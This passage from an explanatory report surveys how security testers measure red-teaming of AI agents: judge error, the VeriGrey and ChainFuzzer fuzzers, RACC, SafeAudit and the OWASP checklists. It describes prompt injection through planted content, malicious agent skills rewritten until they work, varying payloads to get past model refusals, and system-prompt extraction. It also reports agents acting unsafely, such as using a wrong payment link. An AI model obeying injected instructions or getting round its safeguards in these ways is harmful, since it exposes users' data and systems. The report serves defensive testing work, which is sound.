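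Comparisons between systems are unreliable for a similar reason. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems that attacks succeed against half the time, and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The judge could report success rates of 46% for the first and 60% for the second if it misses more successes on the first and raises more false alarms on the second. This can happen with real models. The paper cites a study in which judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding for a harmful one, an error that was rare with other models.

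Studies also count successes differently. In one comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, a new attack scored 89% and an older one 31%. The new attack's result for each prompt was chosen from 392 replies, while the older one's came from a single reply. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining exactly what is being measured and reporting the judge's errors separately for each system and attack.

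The coin-flip study found that correcting for false alarms can reverse a ranking of attacks. The Best-of-N attack tries up to 10,000 small variations of a prompt and keeps the reply that a judge scores as most harmful, which creates many chances for false alarms. In one example, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it.

garak helps users interpret its scores by comparing each target with a set of reference models. Its developers update the set because older models become uncompetitive, but garak's documentation acknowledges that frequent updates make it hard to compare one run with another.

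Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, accepts these criticisms but rejects the conclusion that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless, arguing that their value depends on how rare the harm is. On a test of 520 prompts, a model that fails on 1% of prompts would have no failures only about 0.5% of the time, while one that fails half as often would have none about 7% of the time. A clean result is therefore strong evidence for the safer model. If the failure rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the models would have no failures 59% and 77% of the time, so a clean result gives very little evidence about which one the tester has.

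Kaur's calculation assumes that the scoring rule is accurate. A judge that wrongly flagged 5% of failed attacks would almost always flag at least one reply in a run of 520 prompts, even if the model were perfectly safe, so the tester would have to check the flagged replies by hand before using the calculation.

Chouldechova and colleagues do not apply their argument to red teaming that only looks for examples of bad behaviour, which is what much penetration testing does. If the shop's chatbot reveals order 1042 to the wrong customer and the details match the database, the tester has a finding, whatever the judge's error rate. But the error rate matters when the client asks whether this month's chatbot is safer than last month's.

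## VeriGrey and ChainFuzzer: measuring coverage in tool-using agents

A success rate reflects only the attacks a tester tried, so a client may also ask how much of the application those attacks exercised. Counting endpoints and parameters helps little, because by that count a single message would cover the shop's entire chatbot.

### The fuzzing loop

Coverage-guided fuzzing provides a finer measure for ordinary programs. The fuzzer mutates a few valid inputs, called seeds, and adds any mutated input that reaches a new branch of the code to the seeds. It saves inputs that crash the program as findings, discards the rest and repeats the process, often thousands of times a second.

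Suppose the shop's category search checks for clearance sales and, within that branch, for discount codes. If a random change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing each check, passing both at once would take about a million attempts. A fuzzer that saves the first input to reach the clearance branch can keep changing that input until it also passes the discount code check, so it needs about 2,000 attempts in total.

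Security researchers call this greybox testing because the fuzzer gets limited information from inside the program, while a black-box fuzzer gets only the output. OSS-Fuzz, a service that uses this method to test open-source software, has found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities across 1,000 projects, according to *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026).

### Tool calls in place of branches

Zhang and colleagues argued in March 2026 that testers learn little about an AI agent from reaching new code branches, because the agent's behaviour comes mostly from the model and not from the code around it. Their example is Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, which runs the same code whether the model's output calls for reading a file or overwriting one.

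In the shop's chatbot, too, an answer about delivery times and a reply that reveals the system prompt take the same path through the server's code. A fuzzer that counted branches would record no new coverage for the second reply and would discard the prompt that caused it.

VeriGrey, the researchers' testing program, records the sequence of tools that the agent calls. In Python, a developer adds one line wherever the agent calls a tool, and the added code logs the call before running it. VeriGrey keeps a prompt if it leads to a sequence that no earlier prompt produced. It then tries more variations of prompts that triggered a new tool or a new pair of consecutive tools. In the shop example, VeriGrey would keep the first planted review that made the chatbot look up an order and then send an email, even if the email went to the right customer.

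Tracking tool-call sequences works better for guiding a search than for measuring coverage. When a test of an ordinary program reaches a new branch, the new input is almost always the reason. But an agent may call different tools when it gets the same prompt twice. VeriGrey runs each prompt only once before deciding whether to keep it, so it probably keeps some prompts because of random variation. It also logs the arguments of each call. If it compares them exactly, changing one word in an email would make the sequence count as new.

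The number of possible sequences also has no limit. If the shop's chatbot had five tools, there would be 25 ordered pairs of tools and 780 sequences of up to four calls, even ignoring the arguments. A tester could report seeing 18 of the 25 pairs, but could not report a similar fraction for sequences of any length, because there is no total to divide by.

### VeriGrey's results

The researchers tested VeriGrey on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated agents that MELON's developers also used. For each of 97 user tasks, VeriGrey could run the agent up to 100 times to achieve a set of attacker goals, which averaged 8.7 per task. A goal counted as achieved if the attack worked once. The table shows the share of goals achieved with GPT-4.1, including results for versions of VeriGrey with one part removed.

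| Version | All goals | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full VeriGrey | 70.7% | 88.1% | 30.1% | 43.3% |
| Without tool-call feedback | 59.6% | 79.1% | 20.2% | 21.6% |
| Without its way of rewriting prompts | 44.0% | 60.2% | 10.1% | 13.4% |
| Black-box baseline | 37.7% | 55.2% | 7.6% | 11.3% |

Zhang and colleagues describe this as a 33% improvement over the baseline, by which they mean 33 percentage points, so VeriGrey achieved nearly twice as many goals. The gains were smaller with Gemini 2.5 Flash (from 36.8% to 47.4%) and Qwen3 235B (from 67.6% to 81.7%). The researchers wrote the baseline themselves, modelling it on a published tool whose code was not available.

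Only part of the improvement comes from coverage. VeriGrey's way of rewriting prompts, which the baseline also lacks, made the larger difference. Removing the tool-call feedback lowered the success rate by 11 points, but coverage may not account for the whole drop, because VeriGrey also uses the log of calls when it revises a failed prompt. The feedback helped most with the hard goals, where it doubled the success rate. These goals usually need more steps, so keeping partial progress would plausibly help, as in the clearance example.

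The choice of testing tool can change a tester's advice about a defence. On a third of the tasks, the researchers tried a defence that repeats the user's request after every tool call. It cut the baseline's success rate from 41% to 17%, but VeriGrey's only from 70% to 65%. The most effective of the four defences tested had the model choose the tools it would need before the agent started work, and blocked all others. This reduced VeriGrey's success rate to 17%.

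In a case study on Gemini CLI, the attacker controlled an outside security scanner that the agent used while fixing a bug. VeriGrey achieved nine of ten harmful goals, and the baseline achieved six. Most of the difference came from goals that involved files outside the project folder. Many of the agent's tools could not access those files, but its command-line tool could. A tester could find this gap without any prompts by calling each tool directly, as with the shop's order lookup. The researchers had approved all of the agent's actions in advance. A user who checked each command would have had a chance to stop the attack.

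One of these goals shows why the feedback is useful. The agent tried and failed twice to follow the malicious instructions, using a different command each time, before an attempt succeeded. An oracle that reported only success or failure would not have distinguished the two failures.

The other case study used OpenClaw, the open-source agent from ASEval's tests. Its users can install "skills", add-ons that anyone can publish. Zhang and colleagues took ten malicious skills from its public registry and used VeriGrey to alter each one, with up to 20 runs per skill. Only one of the original skills worked, whichever model the agent used. The altered versions worked for all ten with Kimi K2.5, nine with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with GPT-5.2. This is good evidence that a tester shouldn't judge an agent by how it handles known malicious skills. It doesn't show how much the tool sequences helped,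 because the researchers ran no black-box comparison on OpenClaw.

### Tracing data through several tools

VeriGrey relies on an agent to produce new sequences of tool calls. ChainFuzzer, also from March 2026, starts from the tools' source code to identify which sequences could be dangerous. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Each step is reasonable, but together they run a stranger's code on the user's computer. The model's output reaches the sink through several tool calls here, rather than directly as in Quarkslab's case.

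ChainFuzzer first searches the tools' code for sinks, such as functions that run commands, query a database or fetch a web address. It marks a tool only if the tool's input can affect what the sink does, so it skips a tool that always runs the same query.

It then works backwards to find tools that could supply that input. A tool can pass a result directly to the next one, or it can save a file or database record that another tool reads later. The second case resembles delayed SQL injection. A language model then discards combinations that no realistic task would need.

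Next, ChainFuzzer writes an ordinary request for each chain, compares the agent's tool calls with the planned ones, and revises the request until the agent follows the chain five times in a row. In a sample of 200 chains, the agent followed the chain in 27% of runs with the original requests and 95% with the revised ones. This reduces the replay problem, because the tester can get the agent to follow the chain reliably before testing whether a payload gets through.

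Finally, ChainFuzzer adds a payload that suits the sink and checks for its effect. For a tool that fetches web addresses, for example, it checks whether the request went to an internal address. If the model refuses, ChainFuzzer tries other versions of the payload. Wu and colleagues report that this raised the success rate from 18% to 89% on 100 vulnerabilities. But the 100 all came from vulnerabilities ChainFuzzer had already confirmed, so a tester should expect a lower rate on a new application.

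The researchers ran ChainFuzzer on 20 popular open-source agent applications, using GPT-5.1 as the agents' model.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Tools examined | 998 |
| Tools with a sink that their input can affect | 199 |
| Candidate chains | 2,388 |
| Chains the agents followed reliably | 2,213 |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 365 |
| Vulnerabilities that need several tools | 302 |

The vulnerabilities affected 19 of the 20 applications. When the researchers turned off the search for chains, ChainFuzzer found only 63, so a tester who examined one tool at a time would have missed most of the vulnerabilities. The full run took 68 hours and used about 121 million tokens.

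"Confirmed" means that ChainFuzzer reproduced the effect. The paper reports no confirmations from the applications' developers, some of whom might object. In 225 of the 365 cases, the payload came from the agent's own user. A user who can run commands on the server is a serious problem if a company hosts the agent for many customers, but if the agent runs on the user's own computer, running the user's commands may be its purpose. The other 140 cases, where the payload came from outside content, are easier to accept as vulnerabilities.

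ChainFuzzer reports coverage as a share of a total, which VeriGrey does not. The agents reliably followed 2,213 of the 2,388 chains that ChainFuzzer's analysis found, or 93%. Wu and colleagues checked 200 of the chains it found by hand and judged 183 entirely correct, but they did not measure how many real chains the analysis missed.

### Branches in the code around the model

Branches still matter in the ordinary code around the model. In October 2026, Xiong, Ge and colleagues reported in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* how well the developers of ten large open-source agents test this code. They focused especially on code that depends on the model's output. In the shop, this would include the code that reads the order number from a tool call and decides what to do if the number is missing.

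On average, the developers' tests ran 44% of the lines and 41% of the branches in this model-dependent code. The share of lines ranged from 5% for RD-Agent, a research agent, to 93% for Kimi Code, a coding agent. Averages may not show what the untested code does, so the researchers also randomly sampled 700 conditions, the yes-or-no checks that decide which branch runs.

| Outcomes of the condition that tests exercised | Share of 700 conditions |
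|---|---|
| All | 25.6% |
| Some | 24.6% |
| None | 49.9% |

If the shop's developers tested the order permission check only with the rightful customer, the check would belong in the middle row. Checks that enforce a policy were better tested than most, but the tests fully exercised only 15 of the 30 in the sample. Checks that control the order of an agent's work were the worst tested, and 63% had no test. Xiong and colleagues suggest that tool calls are easier to test because they have a fixed format, whereas an agent's workflow depends on everything that has happened so far.

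These are developers' own tests for bugs of every kind, so the figures don't measure how well anyone has tested the agents' security, but they suggest where a security tester with the source code might look. The researchers' test generator, HarnessTester, targets model-dependent code and found 122 bugs in recent versions of the agents for about $82 in model usage. Of these, 88 were new, and developers have confirmed 69.

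One confirmed bug was in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. Before saving a record of its work, the agent replaces passwords and other secrets with placeholders. It missed secrets in a list inside another list, so they remained readable in the saved file. Developers usually test such code with prepared replies in place of the model, so the tests are as repeatable as the quotation mark test in the shop's category search.

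### Coverage inside the model

If an agent's behaviour comes from its model, a tester might try to measure coverage inside the model. Researchers did this with small neural networks by counting how many neurons each set of tests activated. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RACC* that this is a poor measure for the safety of language models, because almost any new text activates different neurons, whether or not it relates to safety.

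RACC looks only at patterns associated with harmful requests. The researchers ran 100 harmful prompts through a model and recorded its internal state, a long list of numbers, for each one. They then used a standard statistical method to find the 64 main directions in which these states differed. For a new test prompt, RACC calculates how far the model's state lies along each direction:

`activation = v · (h − m)`

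Here, h is the model's state for the prompt, m is the average state for the 100 harmful prompts, and v is one of the 64 directions. The simplest of RACC's six measures is the share of directions that at least one test prompt activates above a set threshold.

To check whether coverage rose when it should, the researchers added different kinds of prompts to a test set. The table shows the average change in coverage on one benchmark across three open models.

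| Prompts added | RACC | Neuron coverage |
|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests | +5.8% | +8.7% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.7% | +9.6% |
| Reworded duplicates | +1.7% | +7.8% |
| Harmless requests | +0.8% | +21.6% |

Adding harmless requests raised neuron coverage the most, so a tester could improve that score with ordinary requests, such as asking for recipes. Neither these nor the duplicates changed RACC much. But successful jailbreaks raised RACC only slightly more than other harmful requests did, so a high RACC score is weak evidence that a test set contains attacks that work.

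RACC needs access to the model's internal state. A tester can get this access if the client runs an open model, but not through a commercial provider's ordinary API. RACC's main tests used models with about seven billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and covered harmful text but not tool calls. Because the directions come from known harmful prompts, RACC may not register a new kind of harm.

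### Unsafe patterns that benchmarks miss

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, propose a way to measure coverage without looking inside the model. They ask what an agent might still do wrong after passing a safety benchmark. Their tool, SafeAudit, turns the benchmark's unsafe cases into short rules and adds them to the agent's system prompt. If an agent cancelled the wrong order in one case, the rule might require it to confirm the order number first. They choose rules that together prevent every unsafe case in the benchmark.

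SafeAudit then uses a language model to list possible sequences of tool calls, work out how each could go wrong, and write realistic requests that might trigger the problem. If the agent still behaves unsafely with all the rules in place, SafeAudit counts the case as one the benchmark did not cover.

Most of these cases involve no attacker. In one, a user asked the agent to reply to an email about an invoice and use the payment link from that email. The agent replied to the right email but used the link from another email, which might have been malicious.

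The researchers tested three benchmarks in 12 simulated settings, with 500 new cases in each. They report that more than 20% of the cases remained unsafe, which fairly describes the average, but the rate depends heavily on the model. It averaged 45% for GPT-4o-mini, 30% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 19% for Llama 3.1 8B. In four settings from one benchmark, it was about 60% for GPT-4o-mini and 10% for GPT-5.

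The benchmark was the same for both models, so the rate can't measure the benchmark alone. A case can also remain unsafe because the model failed to follow a rule that applied to it. In most settings, more than half of the remaining unsafe cases showed a pattern missing from the benchmark, but a sizeable share may have shown a pattern the benchmark already covered. SafeAudit also relies on a model judge, which can make errors.

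Chen and colleagues found that the share of uncovered cases rose as they generated more tests, then levelled off. This may mean that SafeAudit had found most of the unsafe patterns in that setting, or only that its model could no longer generate new kinds of tests. They don't claim to find every unsafe pattern.

All of these measures need more than a chat window.

| Measure | What it counts | Access needed |
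|---|---|---|
| Branch coverage | Paths through the surrounding code | Source code |
| VeriGrey | Sequences of tool calls | A log of tool calls and control over what a tool returns |
| ChainFuzzer | Chains of tools that lead to a sink | The tools' source code and a log of tool calls |
| RACC | Directions in the model's internal state | The internal state |
| SafeAudit | Unsafe cases that a benchmark's rules don't prevent | Tool descriptions, a log of tool calls and the ability to edit the system prompt |

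SafeAudit and VeriGrey seem the most practical for a typical engagement because a client could easily supply its application's tool descriptions and log.

### OWASP's two checklists

Many testers measure coverage with a checklist. OWASP's *Web Security Testing Guide* is a standard one for web applications, with sections on topics including authentication, authorization, session management and input validation. AI4SI's *OWASP AI Testing Guide Table of Contents*, a short notice about OWASP's newer guide, explains that AI systems have risks that call for specialized guidance. OWASP released version 1.0 of the AI guide in November 2025, according to Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*. OWASP still classes the guide as an incubator project.

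The AI guide has 32 tests, which OWASP groups into 14 for the application, seven for the model, six for infrastructure and five for data. The application tests include direct and indirect prompt injection, leaks of sensitive data and disclosure of the system prompt. Other application tests cover bias, false statements and users' over-reliance on AI, which go well beyond a typical penetration test. A tester hired to examine the shop's chatbot probably couldn't run some of the model tests, such as the one for poisoned training data, because the shop buys its model from another company.

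The web guide is still the better list for testing the login, the order lookup and the page that displays replies. The AI guide adds topics outside the web guide's scope, so the two work best together.

A ticked box means less in the AI guide than in the web guide. A web tester can repeat the SQL injection test on every parameter and report that all 120 in the shop have passed. Prompt injection might have only a few payload positions to test, but each accepts an unlimited number of wordings, so one tester could tick the box after ten prompts and another after 10,000. A report should state how many attempts the tester made, in which positions and with which classes of attack, such as the six that Damianakis and Psounis identified.

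### Bounding behaviour

NVISO argued in March 2026 that testers should stop trying to list what an AI system might do. Its post describes a team that launched a chatbot with one firm rule, never to reveal its system prompt. The team had tested known jailbreaks, and its coverage looked fine. Two days after launch, a user got the prompt with a variation the tests had not included.

NVISO argues that more test prompts would not solve this, because nobody can list every harmful input or every acceptable reply. A meeting summary, for example, can take many acceptable forms, unlike a discount calculation, which has one right answer. NVISO recommends that testers define limits on the system's behaviour and check that those limits hold. It says ordinary tests still work for the deterministic layer around the model.

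The team in the story did have a limit and had tested it, but the limit failed because only the model enforced it. A tester can check a limit in ordinary code, such as the order lookup's permission check, with a few direct calls. Wu and colleagues recommend limits in code, such as a command template with checked arguments, for the sinks they found.

Code can't enforce every limit. The shop may want its chatbot never to give false information about returns, but a tester can only sample its answers and report how often they were wrong. For limits like this, a tester using NVISO's approach still has to choose what to try.

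### Whether coverage predicts undiscovered flaws

VeriGrey's results show that tool sequences help a search find more flaws. They don't show that few flaws remain when coverage is high, which is what clients would like high coverage to mean. The best test would be to measure the coverage of many agents, wait, and count the flaws that other people found later. There seems to be no published study of this kind for any of these measures.

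The study by Xiong and colleagues allows a rough check for ordinary code. HarnessTester targeted 100 functions in each agent, so its bug counts can be compared with how well the developers had tested each agent's model-dependent code. The table leaves out OpenHands, which its developers had recently split into several parts.

| Agent | Lines that developers' tests ran | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|
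| Kimi Code | 93% | 5 |
| Roo Code | 68% | 11 |
| OpenClaw | 57% | 15 |
| Aider | 54% | 13 |
| SWE-agent | 45% | 7 |
| Browser Use | 28% | 23 |
| PR-Agent | 27% | 7 |
| GPT Researcher | 11% | 7 |
| RD-Agent | 5% | 16 |

Kimi Code had the highest coverage and the fewest bugs, but there is little pattern among the other agents. The correlation between coverage and bug count is about −0.3, which could easily be due to chance with only nine agents. The comparison is also imperfect because the researchers looked for bugs in the latest releases, which may differ from the versions whose coverage they measured.

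Coverage may predict poorly because a test can run faulty code without detecting the fault. Xiong and colleagues planted small faults in the model-dependent code and reran the developers' tests. The tests caught 34% of the faults on average. About 38% were in code that no test ran, and another 26% were in code that was run without the fault being detected. The tests missed more than 40% of the faults in the code they ran.

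The researchers found the same problem when they tested HarnessTester on 250 real bugs that developers had already fixed. They gave HarnessTester the names of the functions or classes that contained each bug, but no description of the bug itself. It found 43 of them (17%), while the best general-purpose test generators found two. Knowing where the bugs were was not enough to find most of them, even in code, where a wrong result is usually easier to define than in a chatbot's reply.

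Testers can use the Good-Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, to gauge how much new behaviour they have yet to see. Suppose a tester logs the tool calls in 200 conversations and finds 30 sequences that each occurred only once. The chance that the next conversation will produce a new sequence is then about 30 in 200, or 15%, so the sample is still too small. The estimate applies only to more conversations of the same kind, so it does not cover an attacker who writes a review to provoke an unusual sequence. A familiar sequence can also contain a flaw, such as an order lookup for the wrong person.

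Low coverage is easier to interpret than high coverage. If the chatbot never called its refund tool in 200 conversations, the tester knows that those conversations did not test refunds. If it called the tool 50 times, the tester still has to check whether each refund went to the right customer.
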